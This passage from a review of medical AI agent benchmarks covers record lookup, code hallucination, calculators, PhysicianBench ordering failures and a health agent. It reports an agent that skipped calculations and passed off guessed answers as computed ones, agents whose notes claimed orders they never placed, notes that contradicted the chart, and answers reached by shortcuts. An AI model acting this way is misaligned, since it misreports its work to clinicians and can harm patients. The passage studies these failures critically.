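| Lookup | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient number, from name and date of birth | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Patient's age | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnesium level | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Average blood glucose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
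| Most recent blood glucose | 33% | 40% | 40% |

The newer models completed four of the five lookups almost without error. They scored only 40% on the fifth, finding the most recent glucose value, which is surprising because it is the same kind of request as finding the latest potassium level. Mantravadi and colleagues suspect that the strict format the grader expects may be partly responsible, so the models may have chosen the wrong result less than 60% of the time.

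The software around a model can change its score as much as a new generation of models does, so a hospital cannot assume that a published score will hold for its own installation. GPT-5.5 passed 79% of tasks when it wrote its requests as plain text in the original test software, but about 16% when Mantravadi and colleagues ran it through the standard tool-call interface to produce training examples. GPT-4.1 scored about 45% in Moll and colleagues' tests, while *Medmarks* cites 91% for the same model in a differently designed agent, and 98% once that agent had a memory.

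The best results on record reading come from the models of late 2026. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents 51 questions that require calculations on hospital tables. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly, whether it received them in five groups or all at once. GPT-6 Astra answered 47 correctly in groups and 50 all at once. These agents worked directly on data files and could learn the hospital's conventions from 1,020 solved examples, whereas the *FHIR-AgentBench* agents had to discover the conventions through an API. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 51 questions is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

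Claude Opus 5, an earlier model in the same test, got 48 questions right when it received them in groups but only 27 when it received them all at once. It skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the solved examples instead. These guesses look the same as calculated results on the answer sheet.

### Notes, conflicting entries, live systems and the wrong patient

Doctors write much of what they know about a patient as free text, which most of these tests leave out. Lee and colleagues converted their questions from database queries, so every answer is in a coded or numerical field, and they dropped questions that the FHIR data could not answer. A real record may list a drug as active even though the doctor wrote in last week's clinic note that the patient had stopped taking it. An agent that reads only the prescription would pass the test but wrongly tell the doctor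 that the patient is still taking the drug.

Finding such conflicts is itself hard. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tests whether models can check clinical notes against a record's tables. A model has to work out which period a sentence refers to and which entries should support it, and the same fact, such as the absence of a rash, can be in any of several fields. In a simpler test, *HealthAgentBench*, Liu and colleagues planted errors in hospital tables with more than 800,000 rows, including impossible values and contradictory personal details. The best agent found all the required errors in only 4 of 8 audits. An agent could pass an audit even if up to nine in ten of the rows it flagged were correct.

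Test servers also present far fewer difficulties than live ones. Mantravadi and colleagues use a fixed copy of the data, so the same query always returns the same response, and Liu and colleagues load each patient's record in advance for *PhysicianBench*. No new results arrive while the agent is working, so these tests cannot show whether it would notice one. Lee and colleagues left out questions about groups of patients because results split across pages, rate limits and large downloads would have taken up most of the running time. Hospital agents will face those conditions, and there is some evidence that they cause failures. On a later version of MedAgentBench, Moll and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed most often by using up their eight permitted actions on searches with several pages of results.

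Date errors can also affect grading. One MedAgentBench grader wrongly used the computer's current date instead of the date of the simulated records. When Mantravadi and colleagues ran it in 2025 and 2026, it graded 4 of 30 cases incorrectly.

An agent can give a correct answer without searching properly. In the uncorrected second version of MedAgentBench, an agent that did nothing passed 42% of the 600 tasks, mostly because the patients in those tasks needed no treatment. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* therefore logs every retrieval and calculation and grades the investigation as well as the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the leaders when only answers were graded, but when answers reached by shortcuts were excluded, it fell below all but one of the Claude and Codex systems.

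Patient identity errors get even less attention. Every *FHIR-AgentBench* question includes the patient's number, so the agent never has to work out whom the doctor means. MedAgentBench tests this step, but it supplies a full name and date of birth and has only 100 patients. A large hospital may have several patients with the same name, people who have changed their surname, and two records for one person. If an agent picks the wrong patient, every later call can still succeed and return genuine, current, well-formed results. The doctor would see a plausible kidney test result from another patient and could choose an unsafe dose based on it.

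## Experiments on clinical codes, drug references and calculators

An agent that searches with the wrong clinical code can get real results for a different blood test, just as searching with a wrong patient number can return another patient's real data. If the agent records a diagnosis under the wrong code, it adds a well-formed entry for a disease the patient does not have.

A code has to exist in the terminology and mean what the doctor meant. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a program that assigns ICD-10 codes to clinical documents, and treats failures of these two requirements separately. The program looks up every code in the official list, so it never assigns an invented one. It reduces but does not eliminate the assignment of real codes for conditions the patient does not have.

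### What a check digit catches

Each SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which a fixed formula (the Verhoeff algorithm) derives from the digits before it. The code for high blood pressure is 38341003. If someone types 38341005, the last digit doesn't match the rest, and software can reject the code. According to SNOMED International's *Check-digit*, the digit is meant to catch typing and copying errors. It also exposes most codes that a language model invents, because a made-up last digit is right only about one time in ten.

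Two digits in a SNOMED CT identifier show whether it refers to a concept, a description or a relationship, and codes from a national or corporate extension also contain a number for the organisation that issued them. But SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* makes clear that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its digits. If an agent enters the diabetes code, 73211009, for a patient with high blood pressure, the code passes every format check.

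Software that tests only the check digit would also reject 14 genuine laboratory codes that LOINC (2023) lists as having incorrect check digits.

### Coding discharge summaries from memory

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured how often models invent SNOMED CT codes. They used a set of 272 discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave, and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68 of them. The other 204 were training data for an older kind of coding program. Each model worked in four ways:

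- it received the exact phrases to code and supplied a code for each;
- it found the medical phrases itself, copied them out and supplied the codes;
- it did the same but also had to give each phrase's position in the text, counted in characters;
- it found the phrases, software retrieved the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model picked one.

In the first three, the models had to supply codes from memory. Between 11% and 19% of all the codes they produced did not exist in the American edition of SNOMED CT. When Born and colleagues counted each different code only once, the share rose to between 19% and 55%, because the models repeated many correct codes often but used most invented codes only a few times.

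Ordinary abbreviations for blood tests, such as WBC (white blood cells) and MCV (the average size of red blood cells), led to invented codes most often. For MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes supplied a LOINC code instead. One of these, 787-2, is the LOINC code for MCV, but another, 33728-7, is for the size of a tumour. Rare concepts were barely more likely than common ones to lead to an invented code, so a hospital could not avoid the problem by using the models only for common conditions.

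In the study's tables, 96% to 99% of the distinct non-existent codes broke SNOMED CT's format rules, mostly because the check digit was wrong, so they were easy to detect. (Born and colleagues give about a third in their conclusion, but that figure matches the share of all distinct codes, real ones included, that broke the rules.) The real codes were a bigger problem, because only 35% to 52% of them matched the label when the models received the exact phrases. Some of the mismatches were near misses, such as a slightly broader concept, but a format check would have passed these and the serious errors alike.

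### What retrieval changed

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none and the two Claude models produced one each. But the models found a smaller share of the labelled concepts (lower recall) than when they identified the phrases and coded them from memory.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent codes, from memory | 14% | 11% | 18% |
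| Non-existent codes, with retrieval | 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Recall, from memory | 45% | 55% | 32% |
| Recall, with retrieval | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Overlap score, from memory | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Overlap score, with retrieval | 12% | 15% | 14% |

The fall in recall may be overstated, because the recall figures from memory could include phrases that the model found but coded wrongly. GPT-5.2 coded 30% of phrases correctly when it was given the exact phrases, but its recall was 45% when it also had to find them. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 45% and 55%, but a model should not get more codes right on the harder task. The overlap score, which compares the stretches of text assigned to each concept with the correct ones, improved with retrieval for all three models.

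The retrieval method was also very basic. The software compared each phrase with concept names and always offered five candidates, a number Born and colleagues chose to keep the lists short and did not try to optimize. If the right concept was not among them, as can easily happen with an abbreviation like "Plt" for platelets, the model could not search again with better words. Their result therefore applies to this kind of retrieval, and an agent that can write its own searches might do much better.

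All seven authors work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system. They used that system to add labels to the test documents, and it then scored about 90% on them. They acknowledge the bias and present the score only as an upper limit. The bias affects recall and accuracy, which depend on the labels, but not the share of non-existent codes, which anyone can check against the official release. The three models are no longer the newest, so the rates may be out of date.

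### Letting the model search

Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, built an agent that maps hospital terms to concept numbers in OMOP, a common format for research data. The agent writes its own searches. If the term is "CP", the model works out that this means chest pain, searches the OMOP vocabulary service and chooses from the results. Its instructions forbid it to supply a concept number without looking it up.

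In a first test with 48 drug names, the agent returned a real concept with a matching name every time, while the same model without the search tool never did. Without the tool, it gave a number that did not exist in 10% of cases and a different concept's number in the other 90%, so checking only that the number exists would have missed 90% of the errors. OMOP numbers are plain integers without a check digit (chest pain is 77670), so an invented number often belongs to another concept. In the SNOMED CT experiment, by contrast, most of the numbers invented from memory were malformed.

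The second test used 150 terms for measurements, procedures and drugs from a hospital's research database. The agent again returned only real concepts, though by the 3/n rule its true rate of invented numbers could still be as high as 2%. Human experts had already mapped 142 of the terms. Two other experts rated the agent's mappings and the human ones, each taking half of the terms.

| Rating of the 142 mappings | Agent | Earlier human mapping |
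|---|---|---|
| Best available | 70% | 64% |
| Usable | 22% | 11% |
| Completely wrong | 8% | 25% |

Twelve of the 142 real identifiers were completely wrong, even though the agent had looked up every one. The agent still did better than the people who made the hospital's existing mappings, so human coding is not a gold standard. But only one expert rated each term, and the terms were short and had no surrounding text. Discharge summaries are harder because the right code depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "vomiting" and "no vomiting" contain the same medical word but mean opposite things.

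A wrong code of this kind can do harm much later. If an agent records a patient's penicillin allergy under a real code for another finding, prescribing software that searches for the allergy code finds nothing and gives no warning when a doctor orders amoxicillin.

Smaller mismatches are even harder to spot. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built artificial patient records, using a language model to propose candidate codes and separate software to match them to official terminologies. In their worked example, a patient who arrives with thirst, heavy urination and confusion gets the validated code E11.01. In the American edition of ICD-10, this code means type 2 diabetes with dangerously concentrated blood and coma, and E11.00 means the same condition without coma. The case summary mentions confusion but no coma.

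### Old codes and other countries' codes

In the SNOMED CT experiment, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes that the models produced from memory were real but inactive, meaning that SNOMED International or a national body had withdrawn them. With retrieval, the share fell to about 0.6%. Inactive codes have correct check digits and appear in the official release files, so software has to check that a code is active as well as that it exists. A lookup service can also return inactive codes. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service that Born and colleagues included for comparison, never produced a non-existent code, but 3.5% of its codes were inactive.

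National editions cause a similar problem. All three models mixed codes from several extensions. When given the exact phrases, Opus 4.6 used only two, but one came from Britain's National Health Service and the other from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. The codes are legitimate, but a hospital that uses neither extension may be unable to interpret them.

ICD-10 differs between countries in its level of detail. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken wrist. The American code S52.501A specifies the right arm, a closed fracture and a first visit, whereas the World Health Organization's version has only S52.5, a fracture of the lower end of the radius. An agent that searches American records for exactly S52.5 could miss every such patient and get an empty list, as it would with a hospital's local codes. Chouayfati and colleagues matched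 their data to one fixed release of the medical vocabularies so that others could reproduce the result. That is good practice for an experiment, but if an agent in a hospital keeps using the same release, its codes will gradually become out of date.

### Searches that match too much

The National Library of Medicine's approximate search for drug names returns match scores that can be compared only within one set of results. A developer therefore cannot tell an agent to accept any match above a fixed score, because the same score may mean a close match in one search and a poor one in another.

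The API used to return comments about some of the substitutions it made in search terms. In an example from the National Library of Medicine's *News Archive*, a search for "amiodipine" returned a comment that the software had substituted "amlodipine", a drug for high blood pressure. The comment could alert a user who had meant amiodarone, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The library's *API Changes 202107* (2021) announced that the API would stop returning these comments from July 2021 and would start returning an error code for calls with invalid parameters.

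A small mistake in a query can also widen a search. openFDA's *Query syntax* documents the rules for the US Food and Drug Administration's public data service, which covers reports of side effects. These two searches differ by one word:

```
search=patient.reaction.reactionmeddrapt:fatigue+AND+occurcountry:ca
search=patient.reaction.reactionmeddrapt:fatigue+occurcountry:ca
```

An openFDA search that requires both fatigue and Canada finds reports of fatigue from Canada. A search that requires only one of the two also returns fatigue reports from everywhere else and Canadian reports of every other reaction. Both searches are valid, so neither produces an error. An agent that counted side effects from the wider search could make a drug look far more dangerous, or a rare reaction look far less common, than the intended reports would. Leaving out quotation marks can cause a similar mistake. openFDA's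 *Advanced syntax* requires them around words that must appear together, such as "multiple myeloma".

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looked for such failures in 15 biomedical databases that agents can query through the ToolUniverse platform. A language model read the documentation to find likely failures, an agent ran test queries, and two authors checked the results by hand, confirming 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts an API for the agent. The most common failure was missing data or fields in the response. In one gene database, the search returned similar terms instead of exact matches and could not distinguish a protein from its chemically modified form. In the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, a missing filter led the agent to include unsuitable trials.

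The agent usually told the user when a database was unavailable or refused access, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete. The auditors deliberately looked for weak points, so the 91 failures can't be used to estimate how often ordinary queries fail. A better model would prevent only some of these failures, because no model can read a field that the API doesn't send.

### Calculators

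Clinical calculators turn a patient's data into a number that guides treatment, such as the risk of a heart attack or a measure of kidney function. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT on 48 calculation tasks. Without help, it got a third of the trials wrong. Goodell and colleagues compared three aids in 10,000 further trials: retrieval of reference material, a tool for running code, and OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators each built for one task. OpenMedCalc helped most, reducing the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models.

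The advantage makes sense because a dedicated calculator both contains the formula and does the arithmetic. Retrieval can supply a formula but leaves the arithmetic to the model. A code tool does the arithmetic, but the model has to supply the formula and may get it wrong. Even with a dedicated calculator, the agent still has to choose the right one and give it the right inputs. If a kidney function calculator takes creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and receives 88, a normal value in micromoles per litre, it will report almost no kidney function unless it rejects implausible values.

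An error rate of 4.8% is also high for routine use. If each patient needs five calculations and the errors are independent, 22% of patients would get at least one wrong result. These were older models, and Liu and colleagues found that the best agents of late 2026 did much better on calculations from hospital tables.

A calculation can produce the right final number despite an error in one of its steps. When *From Scores to Steps* graded the choice of formula, the patient data and the arithmetic separately on a cleaned-up version of an existing test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. An agent that picks the wrong formula may still get an acceptable answer for one patient but a badly wrong one for the next.

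The calculator itself can be wrong too. In *AgentMD*, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model build 2,164 calculators from published research. More than 85% were accurate in quality checks, so a few hundred could be faulty. A faulty calculator returns a number without an error message, so an agent can choose the right calculator, enter the right data and still get a wrong result with little to indicate the error. Even so, *AgentMD* predicted patients' risks correctly 88% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4 alone.

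In most of this work, the model is told which calculation to perform. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent. Its 118 tasks describe a clinical situation in everyday terms, and the agent has to decide which calculators apply, query a patient database for the inputs and work out the results. A patient with chest pain, for example, may need one score to judge whether she is stable, another for the risk of a heart problem and a third before an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Across 23 models, agents had trouble selecting all the calculators a case required and obtaining data through repeated database queries. They also tended not to use the available code tool for arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best performers, had these weaknesses too.

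### Drug-label calls in CURE-Bench

CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition, tested decisions about treatment, such as which drug to recommend and which side effects to expect. *MedAI* (Cofala, Kalfar and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, TxAgent, in which a small language model repeatedly calls biomedical tools before it answers. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited their own entry, which could query sources such as drug labels and answered 69.6% of the hidden test questions correctly.

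Their logs for 2,079 questions contain 342,515 calls that failed because a required argument was missing, about 165 per question. These account for more than 99% of all failed calls. The failures were easy to detect, and a simple check before sending each call would have caught them, but the accuracy score does not show them. With so many failed lookups, some of the correct answers may have come from the model's memory, in which case the agent would have missed a recent change to a drug's label.

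Demirhan and colleagues also found 155 repeats of a question's opening text, and in 154 of them the system chose a different answer letter. They interpret this as extreme instability, but the options, or their order, may have differed between the repeats. Random guessing among four options would pick the same letter about 39 times in 155, and the system did so only once. If the options did differ, a different letter could still have been the same answer, or the right answer to a different question.

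The failed calls reflect the design of one system more than the limits of agents in general. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) scored 83.8% in the same competition and took second place in its track. It ran TxAgent many times to gather evidence, had a stronger general model analyse that evidence using web search, and combined the answers.

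## Experiments on ordering, prescribing and advising patients

When an agent can place orders, a failed lookup can lead to a wrong prescription. In PhysicianBench, the consultation test by Liu and colleagues, the best of 12 models completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt, but only 28% of tasks in all three attempts when each was tried three times.

The test, from May 2026, takes its tasks from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues began with 185 consultations, kept those that needed several steps of reasoning and several kinds of data, and turned 100 into tasks. To protect patients, they shifted dates and laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and drugs from the records, and inserted irrelevant ones. Eleven doctors, mostly in internal medicine,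 checked that each task and its expected answer still matched the specialist's advice.

Each task has between five and nine checkpoints, 670 in total, and Liu and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent passes every one. They grade the checkpoints in three ways:

- For an order, code searches the record after the run for a prescription, test or referral with the right details, such as drug, dose and frequency.
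- For a calculated value, such as a stroke risk score, code works out the answer from the record, and a language model finds the agent's answer in its note for comparison.
- For reasoning and written notes, a language model grades the text against a detailed rubric.

Searching the record shows whether an order exists. According to Liu and colleagues, the older MedAgentBench scored only the action an agent intended and did not check whether the record had changed.

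### One attempt and three attempts

Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, here averaged over three runs. Pass^3 is a measure of consistency, the estimated chance that it completes a task in all three of three attempts. These are the scores of seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25 |
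| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30 |

Good results on short tasks did not carry over to longer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each complete about nine in ten MedAgentBench tasks, most of which need only a single lookup or order.

Pass^3 is lower than pass@1 because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next. The following task counts for the two leading models are calculated from the published rates.

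| Outcome over three runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every time | 28 | 18 |
| Completed twice | 21 | 12 |
| Completed once | 13 | 17 |
| Never completed | 38 | 53 |

GPT-5.5 completed more tasks three times in a row than the roughly 10% expected if all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent, because some tasks were reliably easy for it. But on 34 of the 100 tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Its overall score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so a hospital that compared only total scores would think the agent much more predictable than it is.

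Running each task three times would expose some of these unstable cases, but not the errors an agent makes every time. It would also repeat the orders, unless the hospital ran the agent on a copy of the record.

GPT-5.5 completed 55% of tasks about working up a disease or assessing risk, but 41% of prescribing tasks and 41% of treatment-planning tasks.

### Where the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by what each one tested.

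| Type of checkpoint | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| Action | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| Documentation | 18% | 28% | 22% |
| Data retrieval | 12% | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each type's share of failures depends on how many checkpoints test it. In one published task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, so if agents failed all six equally often, half of the failures would count as reasoning failures.

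The categories also describe what a checkpoint tests, which may differ from what caused the failure. For example, an agent that never retrieves a kidney result may recommend the wrong dose and fail a reasoning checkpoint. In the closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, earlier errors caused most documentation failures.

That analysis also found that outright wrong conclusions were rare in both models. In most reasoning failures, the agent's reasoning was broadly right but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 failed less often in every subcategory, mainly because it included the required items more consistently. In the eight cases where Claude Opus 4.6 did better, GPT-5.5 made the same kinds of mistake.

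On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, it made many more tool calls, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this deeper search kept its answers closer to the data. But more calls are not enough on their own, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many as GPT-5.5 and completed 17% of tasks.

### Orders that exist only in the note

In the two models that Liu and colleagues analysed closely, most failed actions were orders that the agent described in its note but never placed.

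Suppose patient 4471 is in hospital with her potassium of 5.9. The agent's note says that it has ordered a repeat test for 18:00, but it never placed the order. The error could then reach the patient like this:

1. No nurse receives a request to take blood, and the laboratory does not expect a sample.
2. The evening doctor reads the note, sees no new result and assumes that the laboratory is still working on it.
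3. The laboratory's alert for dangerous values cannot go off, because there is no sample to measure.
4. Her potassium keeps rising, and the first sign of trouble may be an abnormal heart rhythm.

Without the note, the evening doctor would have seen an untreated high result and probably ordered the test. The note makes the patient less safe because it gives the doctor a reason not to order it.

A missing prescription can go unnoticed for much longer. If a note wrongly says a patient with an irregular heartbeat has started a blood thinner, her family doctor may see no need to prescribe one. The pharmacist has no prescription to question, and the patient may not know she should have collected anything. She remains at risk of a stroke that the drug could prevent.

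The likelihood of such harm depends partly on the note's wording. The next doctor would take "CT scan ordered" to mean that the order had been placed, but may respond to "order a CT scan" by ordering it. Liu and colleagues put both wordings in the same category, and PhysicianBench ends before anyone reads the note, so it cannot measure how often a clinician would notice the missing order. Liu and colleagues also report missing orders as a share of failures, which is not the chance that any one order will be missing.

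They describe the difficulty of turning decisions into orders as largely independent of a model's ability, because action failures made up a similar share of each model's failures, between 14% and 21%. But if a model fails less often overall, the same share means fewer action failures. GPT-5.5 had fewer missing orders than Claude Opus 4.6, so better models seem to make this mistake less often.

### Notes that contradict the chart

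Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes made claims that the record contradicted. It described one patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. If the patient still had symptoms, a doctor who believed the note might start acid treatment instead of investigating why the existing treatment was failing.

Liu and colleagues publish one of this model's failed runs in detail. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose body made too little cortisol, a hormone that helps maintain blood pressure. She was taking 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it and had reported fatigue, poor appetite, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. The agent had to decide whether her dose was adequate and write a plan.

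A clinic note recorded that she had secondary adrenal insufficiency, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. In this form, the adrenal glands themselves are not diseased and still make aldosterone, the hormone that controls salt balance. In primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, they usually don't, so patients need a replacement drug called fludrocortisone.

The agent found the note, called it very informative, and then wrote that she most likely had Addison's disease. It cited a high level of the enzyme renin, along with sodium and potassium values that were still normal. It had also retrieved an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which counts against that diagnosis because it is not low. Valsartan, one of her blood pressure drugs, can also raise renin.

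The agent recommended fludrocortisone based on the wrong diagnosis. The drug makes the body retain salt and water, and this patient already had high blood pressure, with readings up to 164/86. The wrong diagnosis would also remain in her record, where the next doctor or agent could repeat it.

Little of this came from failing to find data. The agent made 44 tool calls, and some returned misleading results. For example, a search for the diagnosis code E27.4 returned nothing, although her problem list contained E27.40, a more specific code in the same group. But the agent had already seen the full code and the clinic note. It passed two of the six checkpoints.

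Liu and colleagues also say that the agent named an urgent referral to a heart specialist but never ordered it. However, the plan they print recommends a referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. An agent following that plan would have had no reason to place the order yet, so this failure may be a disagreement about timing.

Agents can also accept false information in a record. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a study in which researchers gave nine language models prompts containing false medical information. The models accepted it in 32% of the original prompts. One prompt was a discharge note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag the advice as unsafe. A patient who followed it might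 delay treatment for a serious bleed. The study put the false information in prompts, but an agent that retrieves a mistaken note from a record also has to recognise the error.

### How dangerous is a failed task?

Missing one checkpoint fails the whole task, so a 46% success rate does not mean that 54% of patients would have been harmed. By the compounding formula, an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of tasks with an average number of checkpoints. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reran PhysicianBench and found that GPT-5.4 scored 78% on intermediate steps but completed only 33% of tasks at least once in three attempts.

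Some omissions would also be harmless. For example, a rubric may require the note to cite a clinical guideline, but a patient can get the right treatment without the citation. Busy doctors leave things out of their notes too, and Liu and colleagues do not report how practising doctors would score under the same rule.

Other omissions are dangerous even when the main conclusion is right. Suppose an agent correctly raises a patient's hydrocortisone but doesn't say what to do if she gets worse. People with adrenal insufficiency usually need more of the drug during a serious infection, and without the increase their blood pressure can fall to a life-threatening level. Leaving the dose off a prescription, or prescribing a drug that affects potassium without a plan to measure potassium levels, can be just as serious.

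The grading can also miss harmful actions. The code checks for the expected order, so an agent that placed it along with an unnecessary scan could still pass, unless another checkpoint covered the scan. None of the 14 functions cancels an existing prescription. An agent that raised a morning dose from 10 mg to 15 mg with a new prescription would leave the old one active, and the patient could receive 25 mg. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue that tests should cover reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs.

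Doctors would have to grade the severity of these failures to establish how dangerous they are. Another Stanford study did this for language models, using the same kind of consultation between family doctors and specialists. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports severe errors in up to 22% of cases. That is well below the 54% of tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in PhysicianBench, but the rates are not directly comparable because the study tested different models, which only gave advice. A severe error rate of 22% is still far too high for unsupervised use.

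The researchers also warned that clinicians are more likely to accept an error from a model that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. A better agent could therefore make fewer errors while its users catch a smaller share of them. In the expected-harm formula, halving the number of errors would leave the harm unchanged if the share that nobody caught doubled.

### Newer models and different software

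The best published score on PhysicianBench was still 46% in August 2026, after Liu and colleagues had tested a thirteenth agent. The results do not include the leading models of late 2026, which did much better than their predecessors at calculations from hospital tables. The 46% figure therefore probably underestimates what the best agents can now do, but the size of the gap is unknown because those calculations involved no orders.

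*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) provides some evidence on the advice of newer models. It compared a clinical system called Doctorina with eight doctors and four general models in 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Doctorina scored 84 for its initial treatment plans and the doctors scored 61. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on overall patient management, and Kimi K3 was close behind. A model can give better-rated advice than a group of doctors, at least in simulated cases. The study did not test whether the models could find the facts in a hospital record or place the orders their advice required.

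*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives models tools for searching FHIR records and has them converse with doctors who only imply what they want and patients who describe their symptoms ambiguously. Even the strongest models tested were far from reliable, and coordinating the conversation with the record search was a major difficulty.

Software designed for medical work does not always improve an agent's results. *MedHarnessBench* ran eight agents in three healthcare environments, with and without such support. The support raised the share of tasks completed at least once in three attempts in 19 of the 24 combinations. For GPT-5.4, the two ways of scoring disagreed about whether it helped:

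| GPT-5.4 | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench: tasks completed | 33% | 36% |
| PhysicianBench: intermediate steps | 78% | 73% |
| HealthAdminBench: tasks completed | 27% | 11% |
| HealthAdminBench: intermediate steps | 54% | 63% |

With the support, the agent got more steps right on HealthAdminBench but finished fewer than half as many tasks. A hospital that looked at only one of these measures would reach opposite decisions about adopting the support, depending on which it chose. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a separate comparison, attributes about a quarter of the variation in results to the software and its interaction with the model, and recommends reporting scores for specific combinations of model and software.

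### Google's personal health agent

Some agents advise patients directly. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system that answers questions using data from wearable devices and medical records. One of its three specialised agents analyses the user's data, another interprets them using medical sources, and the third acts as a health coach. A coordinating program decides which agents handle each question and combines their work. The system does not prescribe drugs or order tests.

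Heydari and colleagues ran ten evaluations, in which health experts and ordinary users gave more than 7,000 ratings and worked for about 1,100 hours. They compared their agents with Gemini 2.0, the model they had built them on.

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 alone | Google's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of plans for analysing data | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Checking that there are enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |
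| Code tests passed on the first attempt | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Medical and fitness exam questions | 81.8% | 83.6% |

The agent outperformed Gemini alone by much more at handling data than at answering exam questions. The largest gain was in checking whether there were enough data for an answer. For example, a user might ask whether her resting heart rate has improved this month when she wore her watch on only four days. Gemini alone would seldom have planned to check for missing days, and could have presented a four-day average as a monthly trend. The agent's plans still fell short on this check about a third of the time.

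When its code failed to run, the agent received the error message and could try again up to five times. This raised the share of tests passed from 75.5% to only 79.0%. Many of the remaining failures probably produced no error message.

Five doctors also rated health summaries for 30 user profiles, and the agent's summaries scored higher than Gemini's. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a study of Google's agent in *Nature* found safety gaps in 17% of summaries, although the agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks. The percentage does not measure how serious the gaps were. If it came from an evaluation as small as the one with 30 profiles, it would represent about five summaries, and the true rate could be between 6% and 35%.

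Safety gaps in a summary matter more when no clinician reads it first. If a summary omits a warning about a drug interaction, a doctor can check the patient's prescriptions, but a patient may not know that the drugs interact. Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, already invites users to upload their medical records for personal recommendations.

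## Experiments on retrieving and using financial data

An agent can misjudge a share badly even when every price it receives is correct. Suppose an invented company, XYZ, closes at $400 on Friday and splits its shares 10-for-1 over the weekend, replacing each old share with ten new ones. On Monday the shares trade at $40. An investor who held 100 shares now holds 1,000, still worth $40,000 in total, so she has lost nothing. The prices the agent sees depend on which price series it requests.

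| | Friday | Monday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted price | $400 | $40 | −90% |
| Split-adjusted price | $40 | $40 | 0% |

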